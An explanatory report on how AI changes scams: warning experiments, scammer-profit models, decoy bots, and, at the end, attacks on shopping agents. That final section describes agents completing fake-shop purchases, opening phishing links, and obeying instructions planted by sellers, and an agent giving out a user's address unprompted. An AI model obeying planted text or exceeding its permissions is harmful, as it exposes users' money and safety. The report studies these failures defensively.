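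By the end of the call, average suspicion was 4.43 in the group without help, 5.63 in the group with one warning and 5.73 in the group with predictions. Warnings made people more suspicious, but the predictions added almost nothing to a single well-timed warning. With about 33 people in each group, the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. The participants knew in advance that the call might be a scam, and the researchers measured suspicion rather than whether people would have hung up or paid.

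Other experiments have also measured opinions. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) describes a survey in which people saw AI-generated predictions for eight chats, four of them scams, and were asked whether the predictions helped them decide. In one of the studies by Adnan and colleagues, 45 people reported more trust in AI scam detection and more confidence in themselves after trying the system. The study had no comparison group, and feeling more confident does not necessarily make someone safer.

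There is some evidence that warnings change people's behaviour, but none of it comes from assistants. In the role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues, the strongest advance warning more than halved disclosures to the AI caller. The FBI's estimated savings from contacting investment-scam victims suggest that people can change their minds even after they have begun to pay. But the FBI had no comparison group, and a call from an agent who knows about the case is probably more persuasive than a phone notification.

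A real scammer also argues against the warning. Kim and colleagues note that when an alert identifies a caller as a fake prosecutor, the scammer can respond with forged court documents and legal threats. If the victim is moving money to "protect" it, a fraud warning may even fit the scammer's story that criminals are attacking the account. The scammer can claim that the bank's staff are involved, or that the phone always shows this message, and wait out the 30 seconds with the victim. Checking the call with the bank's app and hanging up automatically avoids this argument because the scammer never gets to speak.

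Victims of romance and investment scams see no reason to ask for advice. Most of the investment scam victims the FBI contacted did not know they were being scammed. In a poll that OpenAI cites, only 16 per cent of older Americans had ever used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36 per cent of all adults. A chatbot that only responds to questions will rarely reach these victims in time.

An assistant that monitors a user's messages could warn them at the start, before they have grown attached to the scammer. But detectors make the most mistakes on opening messages. Wrong-number texts were the hardest to detect in the Reddit study and caused the most false alarms in Adnan and colleagues' study. If the assistant waits for clearer evidence, it will be right more often, but by then the user may trust the scammer more than the software.

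None of these studies tested whether having an assistant reduces what people lose to scams. That would take far more participants than the experiments on suspicion. Suppose 2 per cent of adults lose money to a scam each year and an assistant would cut that to 1.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 11,000 people with the assistant and 11,000 without it for a year. Measuring the money saved would take even more people, because a few very large losses make up most of the total. Google, Apple or a large bank could reach those numbers by offering a feature to a random selection of its customers first and comparing their losses with everyone else's.

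## What widespread protection does to scammers' profits and to unprotected people

An assistant that stops its user from paying a scammer removes one viable target. If enough people have assistants, viable targets become rare and scammers can profitably pursue fewer people, which would also protect people without an assistant. But scammers might instead concentrate on those who remain unprotected. Herley's targeting model shows when to expect each outcome.

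### How coverage changes the number of victims

Suppose a share *a* of the population has an assistant, and each assistant stops a given scam with probability *e*. The density of viable targets falls from d to

d′ = d(1 − a·e)

The table applies this to the worked example after automation, with a population of one million, a density of 1 per cent, G at $90 and C at $1. It assumes that scammers cannot tell who has an assistant and that viable people are as likely to have one as anyone else.

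| Viable people protected (a·e) | Density | Victims | Chance that an unprotected viable person becomes a victim | Scammer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 8,000 | 80% | $556,000 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 6,100 | 77% | $414,000 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 4,300 | 72% | $280,000 |
| 60% | 0.4% | 2,500 | 63% | $158,000 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 970 | 48% | $55,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 340 | 34% | $18,000 |

If half the population has an assistant that works 80 per cent of the time, a·e is 40 per cent and the number of victims falls by 47 per cent. Direct protection accounts for 40 percentage points of that fall. Only seven come from deterrence, where scammers give up on some people because good targets have become rarer.

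Deterrence has a much larger proportional effect at high coverage. When a·e reaches 90 per cent, direct protection alone would cut the number of victims tenfold, but with deterrence the number falls about 24-fold. Reaching 90 per cent would take about 95 per cent of people using an assistant that works 95 per cent of the time. Even then, direct protection accounts for about 7,200 of the 7,700 people spared, and deterrence for fewer than 500. Deterrence matters a great deal to people without an assistant, but most of the benefit of assistants goes to the people who use them.

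An assistant must also protect its user against repeated attempts. If it has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each scam, independently of the others, it has only about a one-in-three chance of stopping five in a row. Since cheap AI lets scammers approach people more often, a success rate measured on single messages will overstate *e*.

Protection deters scammers only if failed attempts cost them something. With G fixed at $90, protecting 90 per cent of viable people cuts the number of victims about 75-fold if C is $10, 24-fold if it is $1, 12-fold if it is 10 cents, and barely more than tenfold if it is one cent. If C is zero, scammers pursue everybody, and protection helps only the people who have it. An assistant that deletes the first message also deters them very little, because the scammer has spent almost nothing by then.

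The multiples again depend on Herley's assumed curve. In the example where half of viable people carry a telltale sign, protecting 90 per cent of viable people cuts the number of victims exactly tenfold when C is $1, with no deterrence.

### When scammers can tell who is protected

If assistants are visible, scammers can target people with and without one separately. When half the population has an assistant that works 80 per cent of the time, density among people without one is still 1 per cent, so scammers pursue 80 per cent of the viable people in that group, just as they did before anyone had an assistant. The unprotected half has about 4,000 victims, roughly 440 more than if assistants were hidden. The protected half has about 480, roughly 230 fewer. Each user therefore has a reason to advertise having an assistant, although this removes the benefit to people without one.

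In this example, people without an assistant are no worse off than before assistants existed. They become worse off if something limits how many people a scammer can rob. The gang described earlier has 1,000 stolen passwords but only enough money mules for 100 transfers, so each account holder has a 10 per cent chance of losing money. If assistants protect half of them, the gang makes all 100 transfers from the other half, whose risk doubles to 20 per cent. A scam company with a fixed number of workers would also shift its effort to unprotected people. AI loosens the limit on labour, so this displacement is most likely where the main limit is on cashing out.

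### When cautious people adopt first

Assistants do less good if the people who get them were unlikely to pay a scammer anyway. Suppose half the population has an assistant that works 80 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the people likely to pay a scammer have one. The number of victims then falls by about 10 per cent, compared with 47 per cent if half of those likely to pay had one.

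The scammer's profit could even rise. Some people who would never pay still reply and waste a scammer's time. Suppose assistants delete scam messages for half of the non-viable people and for none of the viable ones. The scammer no longer spends $1 on each false positive among the protected users, and the people who remain are nearly twice as likely to be viable. The implausible Nigerian email helps scammers in the same way, by discouraging replies from people who would never pay. In the worked example, deleting the messages raises the number of victims by 11 per cent and profit by 19 per cent.

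Real adoption will fall between these cases, but current evidence suggests it will skew towards cautious users. People have to switch on Google's and Apple's call protections themselves, and older Americans are less likely than adults in general to have used AI to check for a scam. Turning protection on for everyone would reach more viable targets than persuading enthusiasts to buy a better product.

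### Evidence from hidden car trackers

The best evidence that hidden protection can help other people comes from car theft. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, with no outward sign that it is there. When an owner reports the car stolen, the police switch on the transmitter and follow its signal. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) tested whether Lojack reduced car theft in general.

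Lojack needed the cooperation of local police, so it reached different cities at different times, starting in Massachusetts in 1986. This allowed Ayres and Levitt to compare cities before and after it arrived. According to *Lojack*, a set of university lecture slides on the study, they used data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, including data on local economies, policing and age.

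*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 1997) reports that after Lojack was introduced, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Other things were also changing in those cities, so Lojack may not have caused the whole decline. The study estimates that every three Lojacks installed in central cities prevented one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, which suggests that thieves did not switch to them. Lojack owners and their insurers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

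These are large effects for a device that only about 2 per cent of cars had five years after it entered a city. In the targeting model, protecting 2 per cent of viable people would reduce the number of victims by little more than 2 per cent. Lojack had a larger effect because it led to arrests. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, point out that a professional who steals 100 cars a year is almost certain to take one with a Lojack. If 3 per cent of cars have one, the chance is 95 per cent. Police can then follow the signal to the "chop shop" where thieves dismantle cars for parts. In Los Angeles, Lojack helped police break up 53 chop shops.

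A scammer who encounters an assistant usually loses a few minutes or cents. To deter scammers as Lojack deters thieves, assistants would have to make encounters much more expensive, for example by getting a mule account frozen. If 2 per cent of people had an assistant that cost any scammer who pursued them $500, the number of victims in the worked example would fall by nearly two-thirds. But the assistant would have to learn the mule account's details each time, which it cannot do if it ends the conversation at the first message.

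### Evidence from visible protection

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had Lojack because Ford installed it at no extra charge in certain new models in four states and its dealers publicised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to track thefts of protected cars, the same models in other states, and other models. Thieves could have switched to any of the unprotected cars, so he compared thefts in each group mainly with earlier thefts in the same group.

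Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 per cent, from 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52 per cent, or about 22 cars a year. Thieves therefore shifted about 18 per cent of the prevented thefts to other states, but total theft still fell. The increase was concentrated in nearby states, where the risk of theft for those models rose by 156 per cent. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase for other models, probably because the thieves wanted parts for particular cars.

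A phone maker would be in a similar position to Ford if it turned on strong scam protection for all its customers and advertised it. Scammers could probably change targets more easily than the car thieves did, since they need only a different list of phone numbers. Displacement could therefore be greater than 18 per cent.

Crime cannot be displaced onto unprotected people if everyone is protected. Cook and MacDonald report that West Germany required steering-column locks on all cars in 1961, including old ones, and theft then fell sharply. The United States required them only on new cars from 1969, and researchers have not been able to separate any effect from other trends. Cook and MacDonald also cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which found that displacement was about as common as a fall in crime among unprotected neighbours. Where displacement occurred, it was usually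 smaller than the direct benefit. Most of those crimes happened at a physical location, so the review is only a rough guide to online fraud.

### Displacement in online crime

Criminals sometimes make less money when they have to change methods. *Understanding eWhoring* (2019), a study of fraud in which people sell sexual images under a false identity, cites an example from another crime. PayPal closed the accounts of people who sold denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline. The sellers moved to Bitcoin, but their profits still fell.

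Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, which gives them a reason to block more of it. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of authorised fraud over Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system, was about 21 per cent (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the highest fraud rates before the rule, which suggests that the rule was at least partly responsible.

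Yet UK Finance recorded a 19 per cent rise in authorised losses in 2025, and Payment Expert reported record losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. Investment scam victims can take a long time to realise what has happened, so many claims closed in 2025 probably concern older payments. Because of this delay, Frontier Economics also could not yet judge the effect on long-running scams.

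Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule does not cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier Economics could not measure how much, partly because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. The Payment Systems Regulator, which commissioned the evaluation, says criminals are adapting.

Fraud also concentrates at firms that are easier for criminals to use. Plenitude Consulting reports that payment firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received fraudulent payments at 41 times the rate of those groups, measured by value. This does not prove that criminals moved there from the large banks, but it shows how unevenly fraud can be distributed.

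### People who get protection late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many organisations with poor computer security have been safe mainly because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication. As AI reduces the skilled work an attack takes, these organisations become worth attacking even if their security stays the same.

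The worked example gives the same result for individuals. The fall in C from $10 to $1 raised an unprotected viable person's chance of becoming a victim from 34 to 80 per cent, although they did nothing differently.

The risk to people without assistants falls only slowly as other people get them. When assistants protect half of viable people, the total number of victims returns to its level before automation, but each unprotected viable person still has a 68 per cent chance of becoming a victim. That chance returns to its earlier level of 34 per cent only when assistants protect 90 per cent of viable people. National fraud figures could therefore return to their pre-AI level while people without assistants still faced twice their earlier risk.

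The comparison between individuals and organisations is weakest on how protection spreads. A company often runs old software that its staff must find and update. In March 2017, the credit bureau Equifax received a warning about a serious flaw and fixed most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Intruders got in that way in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. Individuals have no such systems to manage, and Google or Apple can update their phones automatically. Murphy and Stone themselves note that large technology companies' spending on security partly benefits the people who use their products.

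However, automatic updates do not help someone with a landline or a phone too old to run an assistant. They also cannot correct a user's judgement. Someone who trusts a scammer can ignore the warning or switch the assistant off, so late adopters may remain at risk even after they get the technology.

### When everyone relies on the same few models

The calculations so far treat assistants' failures as independent. But most people will probably use assistants built on two or three companies' models, so a message that fools one person's assistant may fool millions of others.

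A scammer can test messages on the same assistant that potential victims use. If the assistant catches 97 per cent of scam messages and its mistakes are random, the scammer needs about 33 attempts on average to find one that gets through. At three cents for each AI-written email, that costs about a dollar. Against an assistant that catches 99.9 per cent, it would take about 1,000 attempts and cost $30. The scammer pays this once and can then send the successful message to every user of that assistant.

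Herley's point about diversity applies here, since a weakness that many people share is worth more to a scammer. Suppose everyone has an assistant that normally works 90 per cent of the time, and a scammer finds a story that one of the assistants never catches. The damage depends on how many people use that assistant:

| Number of equally popular assistants | Density for the new scam | Victims per million people |
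|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8,000 |
| 2 | 0.55% | 3,800 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.145% | 600 |

Without the blind spot, there would be about 340 victims. Twenty assistants protect people much better than three do, but only if they fail on different messages. Products with different names may run on the same model, and models from different companies can have similar weaknesses. In the study of Reddit users' scam texts, for example, the models did worst on wrong-number messages.

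One correction to a shared assistant can protect all its users. Suppose one victim in 20 reports a new scam and a provider needs ten reports to block it. About 200 people will lose money first, whether the provider has a million users or a hundred million. If the scam works on three assistants and their providers don't share reports, about 600 people will lose money. By pooling reports, the providers could reduce this to about 200 while keeping models that fail in different ways.

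Correcting an assistant's blind spot quickly helps most with scams that victims notice quickly, such as fake toll notices. In an investment scam, people may keep paying for months before anyone reports it, so the blind spot can last much longer. The correction also has to reach users. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack about two months before it began, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers. An assistant that runs on its provider's servers avoids this delay because the provider can change it for everyone at once.

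A bad update would reach everyone just as quickly. Herley recalls that in 2010 a single false alarm by McAfee's antivirus program made millions of computers restart endlessly. A similar mistake by an assistant that controls payments could block millions of rent and wage transfers in an afternoon. Providers can limit the damage by testing each update on a small group first, but everyone else then stays exposed to the new scam for longer.

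## Using AI decoys to waste scammers' time

An assistant that answers a scam message can keep the scammer busy with somebody who will never pay, while one that deletes the message does the scammer almost no harm. Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or learn which accounts receive the money. Hobbyists have long done this by hand, and AI now lets companies do it on a large scale.

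### Adding false positives on purpose

Most defences make attacks fail more often, reduce what a success is worth, or raise the cost of every attack. In his 2012 paper on Nigerian scams, Herley instead proposed adding plausible targets who will never pay. Each one is a false positive for the scammer, and together they lower the density of viable targets. He calculated that if a successful attack gains 20 times what a failed one costs, cutting that density from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the number of victims 45-fold.

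If decoys looked like everybody else, they would have to outnumber real people nine to one to cut density that far. They do much more damage if they look like good prospects, mainly by replying. In the earlier email example, the scammer made $57,000 with the outlandish story and each fruitless correspondence cost $50, so another 1,140 replies from decoys would have eliminated the profit. If software cut that cost to $1, the scammer would switch to the plausible story and make about $110,000, and eliminating that profit would take about 110,000 decoys.

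### Decoys on the telephone

In November 2024, the British phone company Virgin Media O2 launched "Daisy", an AI voice that plays a grandmother who struggles with technology and tells long stories about her family. TechRadar's *Daisy the AI grandma is here to answer calls from scammers* explains that customers cannot switch Daisy on for their own phones. Instead, the company got Daisy's number onto the "mugs lists" that scammers use to find likely victims. ISPreview (2025) points out that scammers often dial huge numbers of people automatically and assign a human only to the few who seem promising. Daisy therefore takes up the time of the human scammers, who are the expensive part of the operation.

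By January 2025, Daisy had spoken to over 1,000 scam callers. The longest of the early calls lasted about 40 minutes, according to CBS News' *AI grandma fights back against scammers*. Even at 40 minutes each, 1,000 calls would have occupied one full-time worker for only about four months.

Apate, an Australian company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, works on a much larger scale. According to Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, the company says its AI agents have held 2.5 million conversations and wasted 17 years of scammers' time. That averages 3.6 minutes per conversation. At the Russian average wage used in the phishing studies, the lost labour is worth about $815,000, or 33 cents per conversation. The AI phone calls in the 2024 experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues cost about 38 cents each. At those prices, wasting a human scammer's time costs the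 defender about as much as it costs the scammer, so R is close to 1.

Calls were much shorter on average in an early pilot with the Australian phone company TPG Telecom. GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025) reports that TPG diverted over 280,000 scam calls to Apate's agents and wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time, or about half a minute per call. The longest reported call lasted 54 minutes, so a few long conversations must account for much of the total.

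GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, also credits the pilot with preventing over $7.6 million in losses. That would be about $3,000 per hour of scammer time wasted, far more than most scammers can earn in that time, so most of the benefit must have come from keeping the calls away from customers, which ordinary blocking would also have done, or from the information the agents gathered.

Other phone companies are adopting the idea but have not published results. Elisa in Estonia answers scam calls with AI to make fraud unprofitable, according to Telecompaper's *Elisa Estonia implements AI system designed to combat scammers*. Apate and the telecom supplier Mobileum have partnered to sell the agents to more operators, according to ITWeb Africa.

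### Decoys by email

The most detailed results come from *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025), which analysed 18,797 messages from an email system that ran for five months. The system used ChatGPT to write as ten invented people and contacted 2,638 email addresses that scammers had used. A person reviewed every message before it went out. The reviewers sent ChatGPT's drafts unchanged for the first 120 days and could edit them for the last 34.

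Scammers answered 48.7 per cent of the opening messages. About half of the addresses that did not answer no longer worked. In 466 conversations (17.7 per cent of the total), the scammer disclosed an account for receiving money. The paper reports this as 32 per cent of the conversations that scammers answered, but its counts of answered conversations vary, and the lowest count gives 36 per cent. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days.

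Human editing made little difference to how often scammers disclosed an account. They did so sooner with editing, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, but part of that gap arises because the editing phase lasted only 34 days, too short to capture very slow disclosures. Reviewers who could edit left 69 per cent of the drafts unchanged. A company could probably automate most of this work, although a reviewer also catches the occasional message that should never be sent.

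### How the 2026 model works

The email system worked against scammers who had little reason to expect decoys. If decoys became common, scammers would look for them. Satyam and colleagues, who include all three authors of the email study, modelled that contest in 2026. (Siadati works for Cybera, a security company active in this field.)

In the model, the scammer starts each conversation with a belief, p, that the other party is a real victim. If 30 per cent of contacts are decoys, p starts at 70 per cent. Each exchange then gives the scammer a signal, which is green if the other party sounds like a victim, yellow if the reply is ambiguous, and red if it is suspicious. The scammer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

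new p = P(signal | victim)·p ÷ [P(signal | victim)·p + P(signal | decoy)·(1−p)]

Here P(signal | victim) is the probability that a real victim would produce the signal. The table gives the model's basic probabilities and shows how one signal changes a belief of 70 per cent.

| Signal | Probability from a victim | Probability from a decoy | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% |
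| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% |

Scammers move faster from building trust to disclosing their account when they are more confident that the target is genuine. A scammer who is 70 per cent sure and continues has an 82 per cent chance at each turn of moving from trust-building to the false story, compared with 35 per cent for one who is 28 per cent sure. The decoy therefore has to seem genuine until the last stage. Asking directly for account details at that point raises its chance of getting them from 30 to 85 per cent, but also makes a red signal more likely.

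The payoffs are in arbitrary points. The scammer earns 100 when a victim pays, and loses 5 for each turn spent on a decoy, nothing for turns spent on a victim, and 20 for abandoning a conversation. The decoy earns 3 for each turn and 150 for learning an account. Satyam and colleagues computed each side's best strategy against the other and simulated 2,000 conversations at each setting.

### Profit and disclosures

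The scammer's average profit turns negative when decoys make up between 55 and 60 per cent of contacts. Disclosures peak earlier, at a share of about 45 per cent:

| Decoys as a share of contacts | Decoys that learn an account | Accounts learned per 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 20 |
| 10% | 39% | 39 |
| 30% | 23% | 69 |
| 45% | 18% | 81 |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 |

Each decoy is more effective when decoys are rare, because scammers come to expect common ones and leave early. When the share of decoys reaches 80 per cent, scammers abandon 78 per cent of all conversations. But if there are too few decoys, their total effect is small. A bank that wants to get account numbers from scammers would therefore want fewer decoys than a government that wants scammers to quit.

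Real victims whom the scammer reaches still pay about half the time over most of this range. Decoys protect people by taking up the scammer's time or by making the business unprofitable, but they do little for someone the scammer is already talking to.

The threshold of 55 to 60 per cent depends mainly on how much the scammer gains from a victim compared with how much the scammer loses on a decoy. With decoys at 30 per cent of contacts, the scammer gains 53 points from an average victim and loses 32 on an average decoy. If those figures stayed fixed, the scammer would break even when decoys made up 53/(53 + 32), or 62 per cent, of contacts, which is close to the simulated result.

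Most of these payoffs are assumptions. Satyam and colleagues adjusted two of the scammer's costs so that the simulation roughly matched the email deployment, and they say the threshold describes their model and is not a forecast. In Squire's furniture scam, a victim was worth $35 and an AI conversation cost 1.5 cents. At those prices, it would take about 2,300 decoys for every paying victim to cancel out the scammer's income.

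The model also leaves out people who reply but never pay. In the earlier email example, 460 of the 500 replies to the outlandish story came from such people. They already reduce the scammer's profit, so eliminating the rest would take fewer decoys than the model implies.

### If both sides improve

Satyam and colleagues also varied how well scammers detect decoys and how well decoys imitate victims, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that decoys benefit when both abilities improve at the same pace, because the share of decoys that learn an account rises from 22.9 to 36.7 per cent.

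However, imitation is ahead of detection at every step of this path after the start, and it ends at 0.75 while detection reaches only 0.5. The two scales also have no common unit, so a step on one may be far harder to achieve than a step on the other. If detection alone improves to 0.5, the share falls to 11.7 per cent. The model supports the narrower conclusion that good imitation makes better detection less useful.

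The scammer's profit also rose along that path, from 14.8 to 18.4 points per conversation. This is possible because exposing an account does not reduce the scammer's payoff in a single conversation. (The paper gives the starting profit as 28.0 elsewhere, without explaining the difference.)

The email decoys repeated themselves, which could help scammers learn to detect them. Siadati and colleagues found phrases such as "could you please provide the bank account details" in many conversations. A gang that compared its conversations could search for such phrases.

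### When the scammer is also a cheap AI

Wasting scammers' time matters less when software runs their conversations. In the model, cutting the scammer's cost per turn to one-eighth raises profit from 29.3 to 40.1 points per conversation. The scammer also stops abandoning conversations, because continuing them costs so little.

That persistence helps the decoys, which learn a mule account's details in 32 per cent of conversations instead of 22 per cent. Satyam and colleagues gave the scammer 50 mule accounts and removed one each time a decoy learned its details. The accounts lasted for 758 conversations with expensive labour and 543 with cheap labour. Multiplied by the profit per conversation, both come to about 22,000 points. Cheap AI therefore lets this scammer earn about the same money faster, while a scammer who can buy more accounts earns more overall.

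Reaching more people helps the scammer much more. When the same number of decoys is spread over eight times as many contacts, profit per conversation rises from 27.3 to 51.8 points and the accounts last for almost four times as many conversations, so total profit is about seven times as high. To prevent this, defenders would have to add decoys as fast as scammers add contacts.

They could afford to, since decoys use the same cheap AI as scammers. At 1.5 cents each, a million short text conversations would cost $15,000. But they would also cost an AI scammer about $15,000, so R would again be close to 1 if wasted time were the only benefit.

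### Exposed accounts

Decoys can hurt scammers far more by exposing their accounts than by wasting their time. Scammers sent 9,320 messages in the email deployment. If each took a person five minutes, the wasted labour was worth about $4,250 at the Russian wage, but an AI could probably have written them all for under $100. If each of the 466 disclosures led a bank to close an account that cost the scammer $100 to replace, the loss would be $46,600, whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

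The defence was cheap by comparison. Assuming a reviewer earned $20 an hour and spent a minute on each of the decoys' 9,477 messages, the labour cost about $3,200. R would then be about 15 with the accounts included. In the plausible email example, where each fruitless correspondence costs the scammer $1, it would take about 110,000 decoys to wipe out the profit. If one in three also exposed a $100 account, about 3,200 could be enough.

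The $100 is an illustration, and the true loss could be much smaller. The 466 disclosures are a count of conversations, and several may have led to the same account. Mule accounts may also be nearly useless by the time a bank learns about them, since those Krebs studied usually received a single transfer. In the simulation, however, an account lasts for about 15 conversations and earns the scammer about 440 points, more than the payments from four victims. A scammer who can replace the account for less than that stays in business.

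Cryptocurrency payments are even harder to disrupt. Learning a scammer's wallet address may help investigators trace money or help an exchange block a payment, but the scammer can create a new address for free.

Apate now treats account details as its main product. 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company has collected over 250,000 pieces of intelligence, or about one for every ten conversations, but notes that no outside auditor has published a check of Apate's figures. According to *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！*, by the Chinese journalist 张, Commonwealth Bank of Australia feeds the information into its fraud controls in near real time. The bank's customers lost 76 per cent less to scams in the first half of 2025 than in late 2022, when losses peaked, but the bank introduced several other protections over that period.

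To measure the effect of decoys, a bank could take the accounts that only decoys have exposed, act immediately on a random half of them, and compare how much stolen money reaches each half. The bank would have to decide whether it was acceptable to leave the other half open for a few days.

### Who could run decoys

A personal AI assistant sees scams as they arrive, so it could reply to many of them. But replying from the user's own number or email address is risky because it shows the scammer that the number or address is in use, and may put the user on more target lists. The assistant could instead pass the scam to a separate service that replies under an invented identity, though this works only if the scammer accepts the change of number or address.

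Telecom companies can divert a suspicious call before the customer's phone rings and supply large numbers of decoy phone lines. Banks are best placed to use the information decoys collect, because they can freeze an account or stop payments to it. In the most effective arrangement, assistants and telecom companies would probably find the scammers, a specialist would run the conversations, and banks would act on the accounts.

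Decoys can benefit even people who don't have AI assistants, just as hidden car trackers can benefit owners of cars without them. A scammer who cannot tell which replies are genuine cannot avoid the decoys by switching to people without assistants.

### Legal risks and harm to other people

A decoy may be talking to an honest person. Siadati and colleagues' system wrote only to addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting projects, which was good evidence that they belonged to scammers. A first message alone gives an assistant much weaker evidence. The detector built by Adnan and colleagues wrongly flagged two of ten genuine wrong-number chats, and a decoy relying on it would have asked those strangers for their bank details. GSMA reports 98 per cent detection accuracy for the TPG pilot. If the other 2 per cent were legitimate calls, about 5,600 honest callers reached a machine pretending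 to be a person.

The law also varies by place. California, for example, generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording. Siadati and colleagues say the email system operated within American law and passed its findings to banks and the authorities. They also cite guidance to avoid entrapment and protect privacy. Entrapment matters most when decoys work with the police, since American courts treat it as a defence for people whom the government pressured into committing a crime.

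A scammer who suspects a decoy could retaliate by giving the decoy an innocent person's account number. Banks therefore need other evidence before they freeze an account, such as a pattern of incoming payments from strangers. Even a real mule may be a victim, like the account holder in the Missouri case. Scammers could also flood a decoy's phone number with calls, which is another reason not to use the customer's own number.

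Wasting scammers' time can also hurt workers in scam compounds, who may face violence if they miss their quotas. A week spent on a decoy leaves a worker less time to meet a quota, while the company that holds the worker loses only a week of cheap labour. Exposing the company's accounts puts more of the loss on its owners, although a manager may still punish the worker who revealed an account.

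## How scammers can deceive or hijack the assistant itself

A scammer normally has to persuade a person to pay. If that person has an AI agent that reads their email, logs in to their accounts and buys things, the scammer may only need to fool the agent. Even a user who would never answer a scam email can then become a viable target if their agent is easily fooled. Letting assistants make payments could therefore raise the density of viable targets, which assistants are supposed to lower.

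Scammers can exploit an AI assistant in three ways. They can deceive it with something that would also fool a person, such as a fake shop. They can plant text that the assistant reads and obeys, which security researchers call prompt injection. Or they can pose as the assistant, or as the company that runs it, and deceive the user directly.

### Agents that can spend money

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for people who pay $100 a month. In December, it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and to users in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also came out in September (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse*) and is free to use.

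Both companies leave the final decision to pay with the user. In November, OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay by card without having the card number. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the Dot shows the user each order, its cost and the card to be charged, and the user approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The card network creates a substitute number for the purchase only after the user approves, and bills the purchase to the real card. At launch, OpenAI offered the wallet only to American subscribers on the $100 plan.

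According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse also needs approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. A separate service holds the payment details. One payment option is a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

These limits will probably loosen. OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) describes a plan to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and choose when it must ask for approval. But many people may prefer to keep approving every purchase, since most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend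 their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

An agent can give away things that payment limits do not cover. Soon after Muse's launch, a user let it handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) recounts that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer the user's address and arranged a pickup without the user realising that someone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. The buyer seems to have been genuine, but a thief posing as a buyer would also have received the address.

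### Fake shops and dishonest sellers

In 2025, the security company Guardio tested whether old scams would work on Comet, a Perplexity browser whose AI agent clicks links and completes tasks by itself. Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch (*Scamlexity*). In some runs, the agent put a watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it treated the shop as suspicious and refused, or left the checkout to the user.

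Guardio also posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent Comet an email from an unrelated address. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, and helped the user fill in the fake login form. The user never had a reason to look at the sender's address, and the page seemed safer because the assistant had opened it.

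Guardio sells protection against scams and gives no success rates, so its tests of one early product show only that these failures can happen. Neither page was on Google's list of dangerous sites, which fits the earlier finding that most links in scam texts are new to security databases. An agent that relies on such a list has little protection against a newly built fake shop.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested a wider range of tricks in a simulated market. AI agents acting for customers searched for businesses, messaged them and paid them, while other agents acted for the businesses. Some businesses tried to win customers with invented credentials, false claims of popularity or planted instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way only to the most aggressive planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small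 open models sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions.

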